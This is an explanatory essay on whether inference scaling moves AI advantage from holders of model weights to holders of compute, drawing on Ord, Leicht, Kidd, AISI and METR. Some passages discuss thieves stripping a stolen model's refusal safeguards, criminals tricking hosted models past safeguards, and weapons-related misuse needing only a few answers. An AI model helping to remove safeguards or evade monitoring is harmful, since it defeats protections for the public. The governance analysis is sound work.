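# Whether inference scaling shifts the advantage from those who hold model weights to those who hold compute

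## Weights, compute and inference: what is being compared

Inference scaling means getting better results from a trained AI model by spending more computing power each time someone uses it. It became a major source of progress after late 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Until then, people had usually assumed that whoever had a copy of a good model held most of the advantage. But if the best results now need very expensive runs, a copy may be worth little to someone who cannot pay for them, and the advantage would pass to the owners of large data centres. Ord (2025) made this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, soon after reasoning models appeared. Whether it holds depends on the capability, the actor and the date.

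### Weights and what it takes to run them

The models at issue are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that training runs the network on enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights are stored as a file. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the weights of a frontier model (one that matches the best of its time) at terabytes of storage, which is a few ordinary disks. Anyone who has the file and knows the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, can run the model on suitable hardware.

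Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. The network takes in the tokens of the question, does a long series of multiplications with its weights, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a thousand-token answer requires running the network about a thousand times.

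Each pass occupies chips for a fraction of a second and uses electricity. The chips also need enough memory to hold the weights, and memory is often the tighter limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download, has 117 billion weights. Only 5.1 billion are active in any one pass, but the chips need access to all of them. At two bytes per weight, they fill 234 gigabytes. Quantisation reduces this by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes about 59 gigabytes.

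Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens (text that the system has already processed and can reuse) and output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, among the strongest public models in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Summarising a 3,000-word document in 750 words takes 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so it costs 3.2 cents for input and 4 cents for output. The cheapest models from the large American companies cost an eightieth as much per token, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who keeps a log of model prices (Willison (2026)).

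Users of a closed model can only buy access to it, because the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone can download, change and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users then pay only for the compute. Open models have trailed closed ones, though lately not by much. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Moonshot scheduled the release of the model's weights for 4 November. For a growing number of people, then, good weights are easier to get than the compute to run them.

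### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers spend compute on a model in two stages before anyone uses it, and both stages change its weights. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

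Inference means running a trained model, which does not change its weights. One inference takes far less compute than one training run, but there are a great many inferences. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute already went to inference, even before reasoning models.

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The reasoning model still produces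 one token at a time, but it produces far more of them, and later tokens can build on or correct earlier ones.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that on three science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without reasoning would have needed about ten times the training compute to match one with reasoning. Besides reasoning, people can use more inference by running the same problem many times and keeping the best answer, or by having several copies of a model work on different parts of a job.

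Users pay for the extra tokens. When Artificial Analysis ran its benchmark on Google's Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, the run cost $2,407, including $815 for reasoning and $313 for the visible answers. The rest went on input. Many services let users choose how much effort to pay for. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting, 17.70 cents one step up and 88.71 cents at the maximum.

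The price per token is therefore a poor guide to what a result costs, and the cost of a finished task is a more useful figure. Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same token prices for short prompts. At high effort settings they also score about the same on Artificial Analysis's index, 36 and 34.5, but Ember cost about 14 cents per task and Haiku about 25.

### When the developer paid once

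Before reasoning models, the economics of AI resembled those of software, a comparison Ord draws in a later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The developer paid a large cost up front, and each additional use cost little. In 2024, RAND put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, GPT-4 would have to process about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words, before running it cost as much as training it. Someone who had the weights could have generated a million words for less than seven dollars.

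In such a world, a copy of the weights carries nearly all of the model's value, and copies are hard to contain. Sastry and colleagues point out that a trained model is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can count and withhold.

Hopes and fears about weights both rested on this, and the hopes were for equality. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) told the White House that open-weight models broaden access to AI for small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that without open weights poorer regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits, since few can pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

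RAND judged that someone who stole a model's weights could abuse the model without restriction or monitoring if they also had a little compute and knew the architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. A thief can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had nevertheless urged developers to plan for thieves backed by nation-states, and warned that if models kept improving rapidly, adequate security would take far more investment than developers seemed on course to make.

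NTIA noted in a footnote that how much compute people save by taking someone else's model depends on how much inference they need. This rarely mattered when an answer took a few hundred tokens. At RAND's rate of $5 per million tokens, a thousand-token answer costs half a cent, and it takes 15.6 billion of them to match the cost of training GPT-4. If each answer takes a million tokens, 15.6 million answers are enough, which a popular service might deliver within days. The weights are then a much smaller part of the cost of running such a service. Someone who wants only ten of these answers would spend $50 on inference, so training the model would still account for nearly all of the total cost.

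### Longer tasks and dearer tasks

A rising bill per task may mean that people are giving models bigger jobs, or that they are spending more on jobs of the same size.

In an example with invented figures, an engineer costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour job for $5, a twentieth of the engineer's price. If the next model does a twenty-hour job for $100, the bill rises twentyfold because the longer job takes more tokens, but it is still a twentieth of what the engineer would charge. If the next model instead needs $60 of compute to do a one-hour job that the old model usually failed, the bill rises only twelvefold, but it is now 60% of the engineer's price. Another such increase would make the engineer cheaper than the model.

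Only this last case, in which the same job becomes more expensive, is inference scaling in the strict sense. It is also the one that threatens a weight holder, meaning an actor who has the weights but little compute, because a rich competitor gets answers that the weight holder does not get at all. When jobs get longer, a small budget pays for fewer of them and may not cover a single very long one, but each dollar still buys about as much work as it would for a rich competitor.

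Most published bills don't separate the size of the job from the effort the model spent on it. Willison's pelican-drawing test is an unusually clean case because the job stays the same and only the effort changes. For an agent that works on a software project for two days, separating them requires a rough estimate of how long the project would take a person.

### What counts as an advantage

"Advantage" here means the performance an actor can deploy, on how many tasks, and how soon. Someone looking for a single flaw in a program needs only one success, so performance is nearly all that matters. A company that wants to answer every customer's question also needs to handle many tasks. Timing is decisive when an opponent is also acting. For example, a capability that the public gets eight months late is of little use to an attacker if defenders have spent those months fixing the flaws it can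 find. A compute holder may be ahead on one of these measures and level on the others.

The comparison uses three imaginary actors. A person owns a $2,000 computer. A group, which could be a small company, a university laboratory or a criminal gang, has $100,000 to spend in a year. A large operator has $1 billion of compute a year. These budgets are assumptions, chosen to be round and far apart. They leave out skill, which the group may lack, and secrecy, which it may need. The table divides each budget by the cost of a task, treating the person's $2,000 as money to spend on runs.

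| Cost of one task | The person | The group | The large operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks | 1 billion tasks |
| $1,000 | 2 tasks | 100 tasks | 1 million tasks |
| $100,000 | none | 1 task | 10,000 tasks |

At $1 per task, the person, the group and the large operator can all use the capability, and the large operator's only advantage is that it can run more tasks. At $100,000 per task, the person can't afford any and the group can afford only one. The large operator's advantage therefore depends heavily on how much a capability costs per task and how long it stays at that cost.

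A reader can classify a capability by going through six checks in order. Sometimes an early check is enough, because the rest hardly matter if extra spending barely improves the result.

1. How much does performance on this task improve with spending, and where does the improvement stop?
2. How fast is the cost of reaching that fixed level of performance falling?
3. Can someone train a cheaper model on the outputs of the expensive one (distillation), so that the ability ends up in weights that cost little to run?
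4. What does it cost to run an open-weight model of that quality, on one's own machines or through a cloud host?
5. Can an actor without chips rent them, in the amount needed and without being turned away?
6. How much of this will run on a computer that an individual can buy?

How much each answer matters depends on the concern. A terrorist who needs one good answer from a model, a government that has stolen a rival's model and a regulator worried about a few dominant companies could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same six answers.

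## The argument that inference scaling favours compute holders

Developers can use extra inference on customers' tasks, which Ord calls inference-at-deployment, or inside the company to make training data for the next model. In the second case, much of the gain ends up in the next model's weights, and anyone who steals or downloads them gets it too. Ord's claim that weights are losing importance therefore assumes that most of the extra inference goes to customers.

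### Ord's premises

The scenario assumes that training compute for frontier models levels off at about GPT-4's scale, while the inference compute used for each task grows 100-fold. In February 2025 Ord cited press reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running out of high-quality text.

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. A 100-fold increase in inference therefore makes a model perform roughly like one with 25 times the pre-training compute, but whoever runs it pays for the extra inference on every task.

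In an appendix, Ord approximates the compute that a system uses over its whole life:

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in pre-training, P the compute for later training, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the number of tokens in each answer. Someone who takes the weights avoids the training compute, ND + P, but still needs dNI to run the model. If P is small, N cancels out, and running the model takes more compute than training it once the generated tokens (dI) outnumber the training tokens (D). Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, which puts that point at 10 billion answers. At 100,000 tokens per answer, it falls to 100 million.

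The table uses these figures to work out how much of the total compute a thief or downloader avoids.

| Answers wanted | At 1,000 tokens each | At 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |

Only the lower rows support the claim that weights matter less. Ord limits the point about theft to thieves who want to run the model at roughly the scale of today's leading services. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described open-weight models under inference scaling as "bring your own compute".

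Inference scaling also reduces how much work a new model can do when its developer finishes it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. If every task takes 100 times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The developer could run ten thousand copies instead of a million, or keep the million and have each work 100 times more slowly, which would bring the fastest down to human speed.

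Raising the cost of each task 100-fold divides everyone's output by 100, so it does not by itself shift the balance between rich and poor actors. An operator with 10,000 times a small group's budget can still complete 10,000 times as many tasks. The small group loses ground only if its budget no longer covers a single run, or if the large operator can get better answers by spending more per task.

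Ord expected people who pay more to get better answers, and noted that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. In the interview, he worried more that a developer or its government might bypass the market and run a model with a million times the usual inference on work that mattered to it, and that the public might never learn what the model could do.

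Ord thought smaller AI companies might have more room when most of the cost comes with each use, because the biggest seller then gains less from spreading its development costs over many customers. The argument favours owners of compute over people who hold only weights, but it leaves open how many owners of compute there will be.

### What changed between February and October 2025

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the later version in October 2025. In February Ord wrote that scaling inference-at-deployment would "lower" the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. In October Ord changed this to "somewhat lower". The assumed plateau also rose from about GPT-4's level to about GPT-5's, so the thief in the scenario steals a better model.

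In October, Ord also dropped part of the reasoning about theft. In February, Ord had valued stolen weights at the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improved. At that rate, matching a $78 million training run costs under $5 million two years later, so the thief saves less each year. In October, Ord relied only on the running costs, which a thief still has to pay.

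The most important change is a new passage on misuse. Someone who wants information about chemical or biological weapons may need only a few very good answers, and Ord wrote that inference scaling could make such misuse easier because more models can reach the required performance. Under the 0.7 rule, if a frontier model can give the answer, a model with a twenty-fifth of its pre-training compute can match it with 100 times the inference, which may be affordable for ten answers. Ord added the same caveat to the section on open-weight models.

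Ord noted that the gains from inference scaling often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, and that overcoming such a plateau takes substantial research. A weak model may therefore never get past it, even with unlimited attempts. However, developers were raising the point at which gains level off. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

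### Terrorists, rival states and model importers

Ryan Kidd reached a similar conclusion in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), a month before Ord's first version. Kidd started from the price of o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. He expected reasoning models to have fewer weights than equally capable models without reasoning. A smaller file is easier to steal, because limits on how much data can leave a data centre are less likely to stop the theft. But the stolen model would be harder to use. Terrorists who stole a frontier model would lack the money and hardware to make much use of it, and if a state stole one, the country with more chips and electricity could still outcompete the other. Kidd concluded that fewer actors could do great harm on their own.

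The claim about states is stronger than the claim about terrorists, because a state that wants AI for its economy or armed forces needs billions of answers, and at that scale running costs dominate. The claim about terrorists depends on how much output they need. At $3,000 per task, a group with $100,000 could pay for 33 tasks, and Ord's October passage is about people who need no more than that. Kidd also estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, which would bring a $3,000 task down to $30 in two years.

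In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written between the announcement and release of OpenAI's o3, Leicht was more concerned with how governments and voters would react. Until then, almost anyone could get the best AI assistance available for $20 a month. With subscriptions at $200 a month and single benchmark runs costing thousands of dollars, Leicht expected the idea that AI was reserved for the rich to take hold in politics, even if cheap models stayed close behind expensive ones.

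Leicht thought the shift would make misuse harder, at least in the short term. Criminals with little money had been expected to run an open model at home or trick a hosted one into ignoring its safeguards. If the best results need a large cluster of chips, criminals have to buy access from one of a few companies, which have good defences against such tricks and can be regulated by governments. Having so few providers also makes it easier for a state to monitor what everyone else asks of AI.

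Leicht expected this relief to be temporary, because costs would fall and capable models would spread. The danger was that lawmakers would use the lull to write broad exemptions for open models or take surveillance powers they would not give back.

Countries face a version of the weight holder's problem. Many governments outside the United States and China had assumed they could leave training to others and run free models at home. Leicht argued that a country could no longer be a reasonably independent "model importer" without the chips to run the models it imported, and that governments would start to treat data centres as a matter of sovereignty.

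Ord disagreed with Leicht about surveillance. Developers prefer to train a model in one place, but they can spread inference over many. Ord therefore expected that more companies could supply it and that customer checks, data centre monitoring and chip export controls would work less well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes both ideas, that heavy inference may push users to cloud companies that can check who they are, and that it also spreads capability to places regulators cannot see.

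The disagreement depends on whether an expensive answer needs many chips at once or only many hours of chip time. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, a $3,000 task uses 1,000 chip-hours, which could mean 1,000 chips for an hour or one eight-chip server for about five days. If the task consists of many separate attempts and the server has enough memory for the model, a user who can wait can run them one after another. Leicht's bottleneck holds for very large models and for users who need answers quickly.

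### Whether training has levelled off

Ord later wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scaling-up of pre-training had "stalled out". The disappointment of many people with OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 in 2025 supported this. By February 2026 Ord's view was milder. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord wrote that companies were unlikely to stop scaling any kind of compute, and suggested they might balance pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. With that balance, much of the new compute would still go to training rather than deployment.

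New data have since weakened the case for a plateau. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its base models (models after pre-training only) predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also falls. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would mean that the plateau was real but has ended.

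OpenAI's sample is all code, so progress on other text may differ. Still, it would be wrong to assume in late 2026 that base models have stopped improving. A thief who steals a current model gets more capability than Ord's scenario assumed.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because inference can use more compute than training, even while training compute grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported 1:4 ratio of training to inference compute. At that ratio, someone who took a model's weights and ran them on the same scale as the developer would avoid only a fifth of the total compute.

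It is also unclear how much of the growth in inference has been inference scaling in the strict sense, meaning more compute for the same task. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that most progress in 2025 was not inference scaling in this sense. It identifies the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception.

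### The case against

The opposing case is that a compute holder's lead is small and short-lived. Each additional dollar spent on a task improves the result less than the last, and the price of a given result falls quickly. Once an expensive run has produced good answers, other developers can train a cheaper model on them. An actor without chips can also rent some for the few days it needs them.

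There is evidence of diminishing returns. METR (2026) had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, and compared their progress with what the same money would buy in human labour. The agents did better at small budgets, but the best fell behind after about $3,000. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, estimated in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later. In a comment on Kidd's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that developers would mainly use costly reasoning to train the next model, because extra search improves a score at once but soon stops helping.

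Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion to Ord's original one in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They argue that inference scaling narrows the gap between open and closed models, because users of a weaker model can make up the difference by running it for longer. For example, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Malicious users could then rely on open models instead of having to trick a closed one. The example shows that a weaker model can catch up with a stronger one at a given setting, but not what happens when the stronger model's owner also uses more compute.

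Falling prices are the most serious objection, but prices may not keep falling at this rate. Ord told 80,000 Hours that they would eventually hit a floor, though nobody knew where. Epoch AI accepts that its trend may slow, since there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent. It also accepts that benchmarks may overstate what small models can do. Even if prices fall fast, the compute holder stays a year or two ahead, and that lead could decide a conflict or a race to find software flaws.

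Compute holders may still have an advantage on some tasks despite diminishing returns. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's commentary, suggests that some problems may have thresholds, so that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. If such problems are common, average returns are a poor guide to what the largest budgets can do.

### What has to be true

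For a particular capability, actor and date, the argument needs specific answers to these questions.

1. Do new weights still bring large gains when the inference budget stays the same? The argument needs the gains to be small. To check, give successive models the same tasks and the same number of tokens.
2. Is the actor's total bill mostly running costs, or is a single success beyond its means? One of these must be true. Failed attempts count: if a $3,000 run works one time in ten, a success costs about $30,000.
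3. Can a weaker open-weight model reach the same result with more attempts, at a price the actor can pay? If it can, the compute holder has no advantage on that task.

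## Measuring how much a capability depends on inference spending

To measure how much a capability depends on inference spending, evaluators run a model on a task at several budgets and record its score each time. Plotting the results gives a score curve, s(x), the score the model reaches when the user spends x. Spending can be measured in dollars, tokens or hours. The score can be the model's chance of solving one task, the share of many tasks it solves, or a quantity such as how much it speeds up a program.

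### Reading a score curve

If a model's score on a task stops rising at $10 of inference spending, the person, the group and the large operator all get the same result, and the operator's only advantage is volume. If the score is still rising at $1 million, the operator gets answers that the person and the group cannot.

The dollar amounts over which a score rises matter, as well as the ratio between them. If a score rises steadily as spending increases from 5 cents to $50, the range is a thousandfold, but a group with $100,000 could pay for the $50 level 2,000 times.

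Two formulas fit many measured climbs. The log-linear form is

s(x) = a + b log₁₀ x

where b is the number of points gained each time spending rises tenfold. On reasoning benchmarks, a climb from 20% to 80% for about 100 times the compute is fairly common, which makes b about 30. If a 20% score costs $1, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100. On a chart whose horizontal axis multiplies at each step, this is a straight line, and it is easy to mistake for steady progress at a steady price. Ord wrote an essay for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, because many people had misread OpenAI's charts for o1 in this way.

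A percentage score can't follow that line past 100%. For scores without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, people often use a power law:

s(x) = A x^β

Here a 1% increase in spending raises the score by about β%. Doubling the score takes twice the spending when β is 1, four times when β is 0.5, and 1,024 times when β is 0.1. The large operator has 10,000 times the group's budget, so it could finish tasks 100 times as long if β is 0.5, but only 2.5 times as long if β is 0.1.

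### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to run the same task again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others went, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the whole effort fails only if all n attempts fail. Take a task on which an attempt costs $10 and works 0.1% of the time. For an even chance of success, n has to be ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 attempts, which cost $6,930. A 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts and nearly $30,000.

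The cost-of-pass is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Here it is $10 / 0.001 = $10,000, the average amount someone would spend if they kept trying until an attempt worked. This is higher than $6,930 because a few unlucky users need several thousand attempts.

The next table gives each actor's chance of at least one success if it spends its whole annual budget on $10 attempts at a single task.

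| Chance that one attempt works | The person (200 attempts) | The group (10,000) | The large operator (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 18% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |

The operator's extra compute separates it from the group only on the hardest task.

All of this assumes someone can cheaply tell which attempt worked, as a computer can with code and formal proofs. If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to judge each answer, the 693 attempts cost $76,230 including the judging, and the model accounts for less than a tenth of that. Without an automatic check, a user can take the most common answer or have another model pick one, but these methods stop helping after several hundred attempts.

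The formula also assumes that a failed attempt was bad luck rather than a sign that the task is beyond the model. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro solves minor open problems in mathematics 0.4% of the time in a single try. If every problem had a 0.4% chance, 173 tries would give even odds of solving any one of them. But Rybin thinks the figure mostly means that the model can solve 0.4% of the problems, in which case retrying the rest wastes money.

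Models also tend to use more compute on questions they get wrong than on those they get right. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran 19 open models on five mathematics and science tests and found this pattern in 97% of the models. Estimates of inference spending that count only successful runs are therefore too low.

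Their other results are mixed for weight holders. Models with 1 to 8 billion weights often matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and used less compute overall. But accuracy eventually levelled off on every test, and on the hard ones it did so well below 100%.

### What AISI measured

The clearest score curves come from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

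Each model had ten runs at each task, and in only five of them did it learn after each submission whether the answer was right. A run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers. When the text grew too long for the model to take in, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The team scored each run by its best submission, which favours the models because a real user without a checker would have to guess which submission to trust.

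The table compares the budgets that evaluators usually allow with the larger ones in this experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
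| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. The experiment used only twelve of the benchmark's problems, so solving one more raises the score by about 8 percentage points, and the gains varied widely between models.

The team also checked whether scores were still rising at the token limit, and counted a curve as flat if it gained less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had flattened within the usual budget. On TerminalBench, all six models' scores were still rising at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models' scores on AISI's set of short hacking tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while the newer models' scores generally kept rising for longer. Newer models also solved harder problems, and did so more consistently, but didn't always need fewer tokens.

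AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Where it can't, the model may stop finding new answers. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback ended with tokens left over because the model kept submitting the same answer.

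The shorter account gives a larger gain for software engineering, about 25%, because it starts from 1 million tokens rather than from the budgets evaluators usually allow. Most of the improvement occurs below the budget where the table's comparison begins.

These token budgets cost little. At $5 per million tokens, a 10-million-token run costs $50. Even if every token were charged at Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, the run would cost $400, and the group could afford 250 of them a year. A small organisation that can use the model at ordinary prices could therefore get nearly all the gains the team measured. The experiment can't show what $1 million would add.

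McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget between ten shorter runs instead of one long one. This raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse there. An owner of many chips can do the ten short runs at once and finish in a tenth of the time. A single long run has to go step by step, so extra chips shorten it much less, and compute holders have a smaller speed advantage on tasks that need a long run.

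AISI also found that the tokens needed for a task rise with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. On the MirrorCode test, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a program that would take an engineer weeks. At $5 per million, a billion tokens cost $5,000. Spending that rises because tasks are longer is not inference scaling in the strict sense.

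### A famous problem for a few hundred dollars

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

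After outside mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI ran the problem again with different amounts of compute and charted how often its models succeeded. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* points out that even with the most compute, the model solved the problem only about half the time. Rybin compared OpenAI's curve with the curve expected from repeated attempts and found that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster.

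Rybin also estimated what the solution cost. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning runs to 120 pages. Rybin assumed that the full text was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, which is at most 2 million tokens. That many tokens would cost $100 at $50 per million, the highest price Rybin knew of for a plain model, and $540 at GPT-5.5-Pro's price of $270 per million. Since the model succeeds about half the time, the cost-of-pass is roughly $200 to $1,080.

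The factor of 20 is a guess, but the group could afford the run even if the guess is several times too low. The group lacked the model, so on this problem the weights mattered far more than the compute.

The estimate leaves out the cost of finding a problem that the model could solve, and OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. A weaker model may therefore be enough once someone knows where to look.

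### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examines the cost per hour of human work replaced. An agent that spends $10 to do a job in ten minutes that would take a human two hours therefore costs $5 an hour.

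Ord took a METR chart of each model's time horizon at different budgets and marked two points on every curve. The sweet spot is where an hour of work is cheapest. The saturation point is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, which corresponds to β = 0.1 in the power law.

At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply towards the plateau. Grok 4 reached $13, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that part of the progress in METR's trend came from spending that could not continue.

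A later reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks that each model had solved and that were close in length to its horizon, the reanalysis divided the cost of each run by what a person would have charged. For recent frontier models the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew. Even when the analysis ignored every success that cost more than 1/32 of the human price, horizons doubled about every three months.

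The two methods disagree because they divide different amounts of spending. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it solved a task of one to two hours, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. METR fits a curve to all of a model's results, and the horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A success on an eight-hour task therefore raises the horizon too, and a model reaches its full horizon only if the budget for each task is large enough for such long successes. Ord's method then divides that large budget by the horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks.

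Token prices account for more of the gap. METR had based its cost estimates for o3 and GPT-5 on the costs of o1, an unusually expensive model, and Ord suspected that the true figures were several times lower.

The reanalysis instead understates the cost, since the tasks a model solves are probably the cheaper ones of their length. The two figures for GPT-5 can be combined into a rough upper estimate. If half the attempts succeed at $1.29 each and the other half fail after using up a $10 limit, each success costs $11.29. An engineer at $120 an hour would charge $180 for an hour and a half, so the agent still costs about 6% as much.

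The reanalysis is more convincing on the trend in hourly costs because it covers more and newer models and uses the cost of actual tasks. It doesn't show how much a rich actor gains by spending more. A model that does ordinary tasks for 3% of an engineer's wage may also do harder ones at a cost equal to the full wage, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

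### Whether small budgets catch up

A large operator's lead may shrink even if it keeps raising its spending. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made this case mainly about training. They measured performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls with training compute C as

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, and no amount brings it below 1.7. In one scenario, a small developer always spends $1,000 on a training run, while a large one starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Better chips give both developers 1.4 times the compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute by 2.8.

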